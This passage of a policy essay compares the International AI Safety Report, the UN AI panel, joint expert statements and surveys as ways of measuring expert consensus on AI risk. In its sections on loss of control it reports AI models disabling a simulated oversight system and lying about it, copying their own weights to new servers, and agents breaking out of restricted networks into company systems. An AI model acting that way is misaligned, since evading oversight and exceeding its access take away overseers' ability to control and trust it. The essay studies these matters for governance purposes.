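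Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because nobody has reviewed them and to avoid counting the same paper twice. This is reasonable for a study of who works with whom, but owls who did the same would miss much of a current argument about AI. They could include preprints by matching them with the published versions, as Nakajima and colleagues did. Company reports are harder to include, since they often cite few papers and citation databases may not list them. Citation networks also miss what company researchers tell each other in private, just as they would have missed the conversations in which physicists gave up on Weber.

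### Making a consensus and reporting one

An assessment panel makes a consensus by negotiating a text, whereas the owls would only report one. Negotiation is often worthwhile, because experts who argue face to face can correct each other's mistakes. But Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so they suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. Otherwise, the group may never properly discuss an important view, and may give too narrow a range of uncertainty.

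The IPCC's 2007 report shows how this can go wrong. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level, and if it all melted, the sea would rise by several metres. In 2001 the IPCC thought a large loss this century very unlikely. In 2002 a large floating ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula collapsed, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Computer models then could not reproduce such rapid flow, and the scientists writing the 2007 report could not agree on how much it might raise sea level.

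The authors left it out of their main projection, a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, and said so openly. They also noted that the upper figures would rise by another 10 to 20 centimetres if the loss of ice grew in step with temperature. But anyone who looked only at the main range would have taken 59 centimetres as roughly the worst case, when some of the experts feared much more. O'Reilly points out that a levee built for the middle of the range is very different from one built for the top.

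*Discerning Experts*, a 2019 book by Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes, O'Reilly and others, examines this case along with earlier assessments of acid rain and the ozone layer. They argue that scientists on such panels feel pressure to speak with one voice, partly because they worry that governments will treat open disagreement as ignorance. If everyone on a panel accepts that ice loss could raise the sea by half a metre, but only some accept that it could raise it by two, the agreed text includes only the half metre. The panel then seems more certain than its members are, and its text omits the possibility that matters most to people living near the coast.

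The 2007 report disclosed the problem, and its writers had no reliable way to put a number on it. The report could still have given the range of their individual estimates and explained why these differed. Owls working alongside them could have reported that specialists agreed the models were inadequate but disagreed widely about what would happen to the ice. A coastal planner could have used that information even without one agreed figure.

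A panel on AI that cannot agree on the chance of AI escaping human control will be tempted in the same way to leave the question out and focus on harms that everyone accepts. If its members write down their estimates before they meet, the panel can publish the spread even if they still disagree after the discussion.

The owls' reports could change the opinions they are meant to measure. Experts who read that most of their colleagues think an escape is unlikely may adjust their own views before the owls next ask them. Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly warn that authors can stay too close to earlier estimates. The owls could check for this by asking people who change their answers what new evidence persuaded them.

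## The International AI Safety Report compared with the owls

Governments already have a regular report on AI risk, the International AI Safety Report. An assessment panel produces it, but the rules Britain published for it in 2024 also require it to state clearly where experts agree and to explain where and why they disagree. This is very close to the job Collins and Evans give the owls.

### From Bletchley to the 2026 edition

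The series began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 30 nations agreed there to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead the work.

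The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented interim findings from 75 experts in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 with 96 contributors.

AI advanced too fast for a yearly report to stay current. OpenAI announced a much stronger model just after the 2025 edition was written, and Bengio added a note about it at the front. The *International AI Safety Report* then published two shorter "key updates" in late 2025, the first on new capabilities and the second on how developers and governments were managing the risks.

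The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. It still seems to be the latest edition, since *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a November paper, cites it alongside the first report of a newer UN panel.

### Who writes it and who decides

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, but only about a third of them wrote it. The writers came from universities, think tanks and organisations that study AI safety. Most of the others commented on drafts, either as senior advisers or as members of a panel nominated by governments.

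Specialists outside the writing team read early drafts of each part. The writers then sent a combined draft to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They accepted the comments they thought appropriate. The UK government said that neither industry nor governments had any influence over the content of the 2025 edition. That claim seems too strong, because companies and officials commented on drafts, but neither group could insist on a change.

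The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gave the Chair, Bengio, final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the exact wording, so under its rules he could overrule the writers. The government wrote these rules for the first report and called for a review of them before any later one. In the 2026 edition, the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, while the Chair kept ultimate responsibility for it.

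The nominated panel can advise but has no veto. The rules require it to meet at least twice for each report. If its members cannot agree on a passage, the Chair decides, and a member who still objects may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report had a section for such objections, but the tables of contents of the two later editions list no such section.

Governments have much more power over the IPCC's reports than over the AI report. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and a full cycle typically takes five to seven years (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*). If the Saudi nominee to the AI panel objected to a word such as "unequivocal", Bengio could keep it. This discretion makes a yearly report possible, but it means that no government has committed itself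 to any sentence in the report.

Many of the panel's members are officials. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 lists Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but also France's national coordinator for AI and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of the funding agency Research Ireland, said in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* that he acted as a conduit to his country's AI experts. Such a panel can tell the writers what governments need to know, but its approval would be weak evidence that the science is right.

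Britain also provides the report's secretariat. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) places it inside the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models. Britain has promised to provide it until the participating countries agree on a permanent international home. The writers may be free to say what they like, but they depend on one government's support to keep publishing.

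### Which governments backed it

Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated panel members for the 2025 edition. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries did so, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). The United States was the missing country. Its officials had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version.

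It is unclear whether the US government had a technical objection to the findings or a political one, such as wanting less to do with international agreements. Under the minimal default position, governments should be open about which kind of objection they are making, and say so if they reject a finding. A note in an appendix would have been an easy way for the United States to do this.

The refusal probably matters less than it seems to. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so the other 29 countries have not endorsed its findings either.

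### A claim the writers treat as settled

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* closes by stating that there is "a high degree of convergence" on its core findings: AI capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated, the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and the methods for managing those risks are getting better but still insufficient.

The International AI Safety Report gives good evidence that capabilities are improving. AI agents succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes, and the length of task they could complete at that success rate had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. The report also explains that such results may overstate what AI can do, because the test tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others.

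But "faster than many experts anticipated" is a claim about opinion, and the conclusion does not identify these experts, count them or give their predictions. Similarly, the claim of convergence could mean that 95 of 100 contributors accept the findings, or only 75. An owl would have to find out which, because a minister would want to know.

According to the same passage, the contributors disagree about how quickly capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become, and whether current safeguards will prove adequate. These are all disagreements about the future, and the contributors mostly agree about what has already happened. We would expect this from Pinch's idea of externality, since anyone who forecasts from a test result also has to assume that the trend will continue. This is a problem for the minister, because most decisions about AI depend on the forecasts.

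### A claim the writers treat as disputed

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It treats as settled that current systems cannot cause such a situation, stating this without a qualifier such as "some experts believe."

They support this with experiments. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. In the same study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. But models could not reliably complete other steps they would need to take in order to spread, such as passing the identity checks for renting computers, and they lost track of long tasks. These findings date from before December 2025. *OpenAI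 Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes AI agents that have since hacked companies from supposedly secure environments.

The disputed question is whether future systems could escape human control. The International AI Safety Report says that expert opinion on this "varies greatly". It cites six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, and four for the view that they are implausible. These works are examples, so their numbers don't measure how expert opinion divides. The report does not estimate how many experts hold each view, or say whether people who study the control of AI differ from other AI researchers.

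The International AI Safety Report does better at explaining why experts disagree. For humans to lose control of AI, it would need the necessary capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and to be deployed somewhere that gave it the opportunity. Experts make different predictions about all three. This breakdown is useful to a minister, who can do little about what AI will eventually be capable of but can restrict which systems it can access.

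The sceptics also have two different reasons for their view. Some think AI will never have the necessary capabilities, while others think monitoring will detect and stop dangerous behaviour. If a government heard only that many experts find loss of control implausible, and then cut its budget for monitoring AI, it would remove the safeguard that some of those experts were relying on. The International AI Safety Report mentions both reasons in a single sentence but does not say how common each is, which an owl could find out by talking to the sceptics.

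The wording has also changed between editions. Computer Weekly quotes the 2025 edition as describing three groups of experts. One considered loss of control implausible, another considered it likely, and a third thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe. The 2026 edition describes only two groups, those who find it implausible and those who find it likely enough to merit attention. Perhaps fewer experts now think it likely, or perhaps the description was only shortened. Readers could tell which if the report put the same question to the same kinds of people every year.

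### Words instead of a scale

Unlike the IPCC, the International AI Safety Report does not grade its findings on a fixed scale of confidence. It describes the evidence in ordinary words and refers to "some", "many" or "most" experts. For example, its introduction says that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve", without specifying who these experts are.

Ordinary words have some advantages. A minister can't learn why experts disagree from a grade of "limited evidence, low agreement" on the IPCC's scale, but she can learn a good deal about it from the AI report's few pages on loss of control. But she cannot use ordinary words to compare findings. According to the report, "some experts" take extinction seriously and "some" economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost to AI, though these might be very different shares of each group.

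The International AI Safety Report does give numbers where other researchers have collected them. In one pilot study, participants estimated how likely it was that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. Experts in forecasting AI gave a median answer of 20 per cent, while "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction, said 8 per cent. This part of the report is the most like what the owls would write, because it names two groups and shows how far apart their estimates are.

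More often, the report lists possibilities without indicating how many experts favour each. The OECD supplied four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stalled progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. The report describes all four as plausible. A minister planning for 2030 would reasonably ask whether experts think them equally plausible, but the report doesn't include that information.

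### Criticism of scope and tone

The fullest published criticism comes from Pouget and colleagues, who wrote about the interim version after a workshop in July 2024. They were not hostile, and called it the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI. At least one of them, Kwan Yee Ng of the consultancy Concordia AI, had helped to write it. But they listed several limitations:

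- It covered only general-purpose AI, leaving out facial recognition and the algorithms that recommend videos and posts, which already affect many people.
- It covered risks, although many governments care at least as much about benefits.
- Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich.
- Britain had set the procedures by itself and given the Chair full editorial control.
- The writers used only published sources, with no means of considering companies' confidential data or hearing from the public.

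The UK government says instead that the Chair and the panel agreed to the procedures. Both accounts could be true if the government drafted the procedures and the Chair and the panel accepted them afterwards.

The report's scope has since moved further in the direction that Pouget and colleagues described. The 2026 edition drops bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition covered, and concentrates on risks that arise with the most capable AI. Bengio explains in the foreword that this helps it complement the UN panel. Pouget and colleagues had recommended a similar division, with a broad UN report that governments help to write and a narrower annual one led by scientists. They also wanted the narrower report to include more of the world, which has not happened.

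Wynne's criticism of the European food authority applies here too, because the choice of scope can affect what readers conclude. The International AI Safety Report acknowledges in a footnote that it left the subject of biased AI to others, but someone who compares the two editions could miss this and might think that experts had stopped worrying about it.

Seoighe, the Irish nominee, called the tone of the interim version "excessively negative". After the 2025 edition he defended its focus, telling Silicon Republic that the job had been to ask what could go wrong. This fairly answers anyone who wanted more about benefits. But a report on risks can still make each risk sound worse than the evidence warrants. Checking for that would require comparing the report's wording with what specialists in each risk think.

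Praise from Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who helped to write both full editions, is some evidence that the report's tone was about right. He complained in Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* that debate had shifted towards "arguments based on speculation and existential risks of AI", yet he valued the report as an evidence-based overview. Bengio sees the danger very differently, and told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that it faced an "unprecedented threat" from AI (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Under Miller's condition of social diversity, a text that both of them could accept is more credible than one written entirely by either's allies.

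Bengio's campaigning creates a difficulty because he also has the final say on how the report describes people who disagree with him. Evans's account of the two phases allows one person to do both jobs, and Harvey Brooks managed something like it when he accepted a critique that hurt his own cause. But readers can't see how Bengio settled arguments over the wording. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) also names him as a co-chair of the UN panel, so his judgement now affects two of the main sources that governments rely on. It would help if somebody who had not taken a public side had the final say on passages about expert disagreement.

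### Is it neutral on policy?

The International AI Safety Report recommends no specific policies, but journalists keep reporting that it does. IISD, a think tank that reports on international negotiations, wrote that the 2026 edition "recommends layering multiple approaches" to managing risk. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* says the edition "calls for" better protection of critical infrastructure and new tools to detect AI-generated content.

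Both go further than the text. The International AI Safety Report claims that several safeguards together work better than one, which a person could believe while opposing any law that required them. It gives infrastructure and detection tools as examples of how societies can prepare for AI-related shocks. Such claims belong in the technical phase because evidence could show they are wrong.

In a few places, though, the writers come close to giving advice. They say that policymakers working on loss of control "must prepare for a risk" whose likelihood is uncertain, and they call planning for several different futures "essential". An expert who finds loss of control implausible might think that preparing for it wastes money. It would be more neutral to say that if a government wants to guard against loss of control, it should know that the preparations may take a long time. That would leave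 the government to decide whether the precaution is worth the cost.

### The report and the owls side by side

| | International AI Safety Report | The owls |
|---|---|---|
| Members' expertise | Mostly specialists in AI, its effects and its governance | Mainly social scientists who study science, with some natural scientists |
| Object of study | Evidence about what AI can do, its risks and how to manage them | What the relevant experts believe, and how firmly |
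| Method | Review published work, draft a text and revise it after comments | Learn from long contact with specialists who agrees with whom, and whether a dispute is genuine |
| Output | A long review of the evidence that describes disagreements in words | A statement of the content and strength of the consensus |
| Independence | The Chair decides the wording, Britain provides the secretariat and governments nominate the panel | A separate institution, which answers questions that ministers choose |
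| Stance on policy | Recommends no specific policies | Says nothing about what the government should do |

The report most resembles the owls in how it handles loss of control. A minister who reads those pages learns that the dispute is real and what it is about. In Weinel's terms, the dispute passes the test of explicit argument, since specialists are still answering each other. If a company told the minister that scientists had dismissed the idea, or a campaigner told her that they all expected it, she could use the report to show that the claim was wrong. The owls would have given South Africa's parliament the same kind of help in 1999.

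One objection to treating the writers as owls is that they are assessing their own fields. Stephen Casper of MIT, for example, was one of the writers, and the 2026 edition takes a figure on AI agents from a survey on which he was first author. This is not improper, since people who have surveyed AI agents are well placed to write about them. But their expertise does not make them good at reporting what their colleagues believe, which is why Collins and Evans want mainly sociologists. At least one of the senior advisers, Alondra Nelson, has a background closer to an owl's, as a sociologist who studies science and technology. She and the other advisers had the role of commenting on a draft about the evidence.

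Governments set the report's scope, but this does not distinguish it from the owls, because Collins and Evans also want politicians to ask the questions. Governments chose the subject at Bletchley, and Bengio has decided the details since then. He may have more freedom than the owls would, since he could drop four topics in 2026 on his own authority.

The most important difference is that nobody working on the report measures what experts think. The writers have to support their statements with good sources, and a field's opinion may not appear in any source, as Weber's case showed. They belong to the AI field and presumably hear their colleagues' opinions, but they can hardly cite what someone told them at a conference.

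The number of contributors does not make up for this, because Bengio appointed the writers and governments nominated the panel. Even complete agreement among the "over 100 experts" would not show that other AI researchers agreed. According to the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it, including its Chair, which is what one would expect from Miller's definition of a consensus.

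The writers could fairly easily remedy part of this with the private estimates that Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend. If the secretariat collected these estimates on the core findings and published separate ranges for the writers and the government nominees, the report could quantify phrases like "a high degree of convergence".

These numbers would still describe only people who had agreed to take part. Researchers who think AI safety is a misguided subject may have little interest in helping to write the report, and some company employees may not be allowed to. The owls could interview both groups if they had spent enough time in the field to know whom to ask.

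## The UN scientific panel on AI and joint statements by AI experts

The International AI Safety Report began as one government's project. In August 2025, UN member states set up a body with a similar job, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the Panel").

### What the General Assembly asked for

The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI but do no new research. They publish one report a year, and shorter "thematic briefs" when they think one is needed. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they may tell a government that a safeguard often fails but not recommend a law requiring a better one. The resolution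 excludes military uses of AI from their work.

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies and others discuss how to govern AI. The Panel presents its annual report there. On paper, this arrangement fits Collins and Evans's two phases. The Panel's co-chairs may also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records an Assembly briefing on 19 June 2026, twelve days before the Panel published its first report.

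The Panel's members themselves took on the task of finding out how far experts agree, which isn't in the resolution. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements" as well as evidence, which is close to the work of the owls.

### Choosing the members

The UN Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people for the panel, and the General Assembly appoints them. He must consider their expertise in AI and related fields and the balance between regions and between men and women. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so if appointed.

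More than 2,600 people applied for the panel's 40 seats, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The UN General Assembly had adopted the founding resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the members, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and two abstentions. American diplomats argued that the UN should not be governing AI, but this political objection is not evidence that the 40 people were badly chosen.

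### What the Panel published in 2026

The members first met in March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The report covers much more than the International AI Safety Report, including farming, schools, jobs, human rights and the languages that AI handles badly.

According to its disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the earlier UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, uses almost the same sentence but describes the agreement as a "majority consensus". A majority of 40 people is at least 21. "Broad" presumably means more than that, but the members don't say how many.

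Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the Panel has smoothed over its disagreements. They want it to publish the level of support that counts as consensus, explain how it treats minority views, and use graded language for confidence. This criticism is mostly fair, because a reader cannot tell whether any members objected, or to which findings.

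The pages on the economy are better. They report a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and skilled forecasters. The economists' median forecast was that American productivity would grow by about 1.2 per cent a year by 2030, or nearly 2 per cent if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement was among people asked to assume the same rate of progress in AI, who differed over how the economy would respond. Knowing this helps a finance minister see which argument to follow.

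The Panel's members write that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, but they do not report how likely experts think a loss of control is. They also list seven examples of areas where they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs and its use by terrorists to make biological weapons. The list does not include loss of control, although experts disagree about it at least as much as about the listed areas.

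The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI returned to the subject in September with its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing had got past network restrictions and broken into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes the brief as acknowledging that some experts find human extinction plausible, that others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate of the risk exists. That is honest, but the Panel could also have said roughly how many specialists hold each view, even if nobody knows which view is right.

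### How well the Panel avoids prescribing policy

In the brief, the Panel describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, and offers these approaches as options rather than recommendations. It was less careful about this distinction in the preliminary report, where it wrote that AI agents are a change that "demands action" and that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems. It also called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. A minister could accept all the report's evidence and still prefer to hold those talks elsewhere.

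The publicity goes further. UN News (2026) reports that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, launched the preliminary report by telling governments "do not wait". He was entitled to say this as a political figure speaking for himself. Xinhua quotes a press release in which Maria Ressa, a co-chair of the Panel, warned that humanity would miss out on the gains from AI if the world stayed on its present course. Her warning is harder to classify, since she is supposed to be reporting evidence.

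The press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Journalists turned this into advice. Global Issues ran the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), although the brief only listed stronger safeguards as an option. Many ministers will read the press release but not the brief, so the ban on prescribing policy should cover both.

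### Does political appointment break the separation of phases?

Evans allows politicians to frame the question that experts answer, and the General Assembly did so when it chose the panel's subject and excluded military AI. Appointing the panel's members goes beyond framing the question because it decides who answers it, and Collins and Evans regard the choice of relevant experts as a technical judgement.

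The rule about nationality is clearly political. By the Panel's own figures, American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, but the two countries have only four of the 40 members. Someone choosing members only for their knowledge of the most capable models would not choose this way. Nationality is a poor guide to where people work, though. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology company.

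Regional balance also has technical advantages. The Panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, once turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A panel drawn entirely from California and Beijing might never have looked for such a mistake. By Miller's condition of social diversity, agreement among people from dozens of countries is also stronger evidence than agreement among colleagues.

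Governments also have little control over the members after appointing them. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government, and the Panel has full discretion over what goes into its reports. Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the reports do not need line-by-line approval from governments. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article by a negotiator for the developing countries, those countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations, but richer countries opposed giving governments any such influence.

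Appointment alone therefore mostly affects how the work is framed, and governments have more opportunity to influence the Panel afterwards. The General Assembly may decide in its 2027 review whether to continue the Panel, which gives members a reason to avoid displeasing too many governments before then. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for the first report, but Tucker and colleagues found no information on the amounts or conditions. They also note that the members' declarations of interest are not public, whereas the European Medicines Agency puts those of its experts in a searchable database. Publishing the declarations would take little effort and would let outsiders check whether members meet the norm of disinterestedness.

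Much of the criticism concerns choices that no government seems to have made. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the Panel defines AI without mentioning the people who build it, and thinks this will make it harder to hold them responsible. Tucker and colleagues similarly blame the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's conduct, and accuse the Panel of treating it as a fault in the model. This is somewhat unfair, because the Panel discusses legal liability in the brief and says in its press release that the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. But both criticisms resemble Wynne's criticism of the European food authority, because scientists can bring a political choice into the technical phase through a definition or a choice of case, regardless of how they were selected.

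### Four kinds of joint statement

AI experts also write joint texts without any government appointing them. Ministers often hear these texts described as "what the experts say", but the experts came together in very different ways.

**The Singapore Consensus (2025).** In April 2025 Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese universities and from rival AI companies. They agreed on priorities for AI safety research in three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. The organisers circulated a draft and revised it after comments, so participants who disagreed could ask for changes. The final text presents what the group broadly shared and does not record who objected to what.

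The agreement in the Singapore Consensus was probably easier to reach than one about danger. A researcher who expects catastrophe and one who thinks the fear is overblown can both want a better test for deception, since each expects the results to support their view. The document therefore shows that researchers agree about what they don't know, but a minister can learn little from it about how worried they are.

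**The International Dialogues on AI Safety** are small, invitation-only meetings of senior scientists, mainly from China and the West. The participants first met near Oxford in 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025, and issued a statement each time. In Beijing they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. In Shanghai they pointed to evidence that AI systems already deceive people, and asked governments to agree on red lines that others could verify.

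Someone at the Shanghai meeting might have accepted the evidence of deception but doubted that an international agreement would work. They could have expressed this doubt only by not signing, and readers would not have known which part they rejected.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, asked AI scientists and other prominent people to sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

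The sentence was short so that people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign it, but its brevity also makes it hard to interpret. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could sign it as readily as one who puts it at 50 per cent, because a 1 per cent chance is enough to make something a global priority. People could not record their estimate, or their reason for refusing to sign.

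In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The first signatories included Hinton and Bengio, but also Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Anyone could sign, and more than 100,000 people did.

The signatories would lift the ban only with strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. They did not say who would decide whether that consensus existed. A government that adopted this policy would need a body much like the owls, because the companies would have strong reasons to announce a consensus early and their opponents would have strong reasons to deny it.

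### Evidence, research agendas and policies

A joint text by AI experts can assess evidence, set out an agreed research agenda or urge a policy. The International AI Safety Report assesses evidence.

| Text | Who took part | Could they record dissent? | Main function |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel's preliminary report and brief | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly | Only through a general disclaimer | Assesses evidence, with some policy advice |
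| Singapore Consensus | More than 100 invited researchers and others | By commenting on drafts | Agrees a research agenda |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | A small invited group of scientists | By not signing | Urges policies, with some claims about evidence |
| Statement on extinction risk | AI scientists and other prominent people | By not signing | Urges a policy, in very general terms |
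| Call to prohibit superintelligence | Anyone | By not signing | Urges a policy |

The classification matters because people often cite a text in one group as if it belonged to another. Campaigners and journalists have used the 2023 statement as evidence that experts expect extinction, but its signatories agreed only about priorities and were not reporting a research finding.

Scientists may properly urge a policy in the political phase, but the minimal default position does not cover such appeals. A government may therefore ignore the call for a ban without acknowledging that it is overruling an expert consensus, though it should not say that experts have found no danger.

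### Why signatures don't show a share

Suppose there are *N* researchers in a field, a share *p* of them agree with a statement, and a researcher who agrees has a chance *r* of hearing about it and bothering to sign. The number of signatures should then be about

$$S = N \times p \times r$$

Readers see only the number of signatures, *S*. Suppose 500 out of 10,000 researchers sign a statement. If half of those who agree with it sign, then 10 per cent of the field agrees. If only one in 16 of them signs, then 80 per cent agrees. The list of names looks the same in both cases. Some people who agree don't sign because their employer would mind or because they never sign anything, and readers can't tell them from people who think the statement is nonsense.

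The General Assembly's vote on the Panel shows what a list of supporters leaves out. Of the 193 member states, 117 voted yes, two voted no, two abstained and 72 did not vote. If the UN had published only the names of the 117 supporters, a reader could have assumed that the other 76 states opposed it.

Adding more signatures or more famous signatories to a joint statement doesn't show how divided experts are. The call to prohibit superintelligence has far more signatures than the statement on extinction risk, but mainly because anyone could sign it. In September 2026, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that leading figures had backed a new warning. On the same day, Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that it had divided scientists and that the Pentagon had rejected it. Both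 reports could be accurate, but a minister couldn't tell from either headline whether the split was nine to one or even.

The number of texts is also a poor measure of expert consensus, because the same people were involved in many of them. Bengio co-chairs the Panel, chairs the International AI Safety Report, helped plan the Singapore meeting and convene the International Dialogues, and signed both the 2023 statement and the 2025 call. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had a part in the last four of these. A minister who read all these documents might think that six groups of experts had reached similar conclusions independently.

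Signatures are still good evidence that a view has serious supporters. Part of the purpose of the 2023 statement was to make it common knowledge that many experts took the worst risks seriously. An owl could also start from a list of names and ask the people who were invited but did not sign why they hadn't. For the smaller meetings, where the organisers know whom they asked, this would take a few days of telephone calls.

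## Surveys of AI experts and the choice of whom to count

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most capable models. Unlike a list of signatures, a survey also counts the people who disagree, and it is the closest thing governments have to a measurement of how expert opinion on AI is distributed. But the result depends on whom the surveyors invited, who replied and what the question was. The figure also combines support for slowing with support for stopping, so it includes both people who want the next model to arrive six months later and people who want no more models at all.

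In *How Policymakers Can Get a Rigorous Assessment of Scientific Opinion*, Javeline recommends surveys for young fields, which have too few published papers to show what scientists think. Researchers would define the relevant population, list its members, and question all of them or a sample. Javeline and her colleagues tried this with a proposal to move endangered species to places with a more suitable climate. They surveyed 2,329 environmental biologists, all of whom had published in the top quarter of ecology journals. For AI, defining the population is the hardest step.

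### Whom the surveyors ask

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) chose the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. The panel began with 339 experts: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies, and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on AI risk, paid for part of the project.

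O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed a much broader group. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI preprints online since 2020, and analysed 4,260 replies. Their reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey, but the final analysis included only about 4 per cent of those invited.

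Low response rates are normal in this field, and they matter most when the people who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose half of all AI researchers are worried about a catastrophe. If 10 per cent of the worried researchers answer an email about AI risk, and only 5 per cent of the others do, two-thirds of the replies will come from worried people. A larger sample would have the same bias if the response rates stayed the same.

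The best-known older survey is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 researchers answered that October. AI Impacts had asked almost identical questions in 2016 and 2022. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date by which respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Some of that change might reflect who answered, since the 2023 survey drew on authors from six conferences and journals, up from two in 2022.

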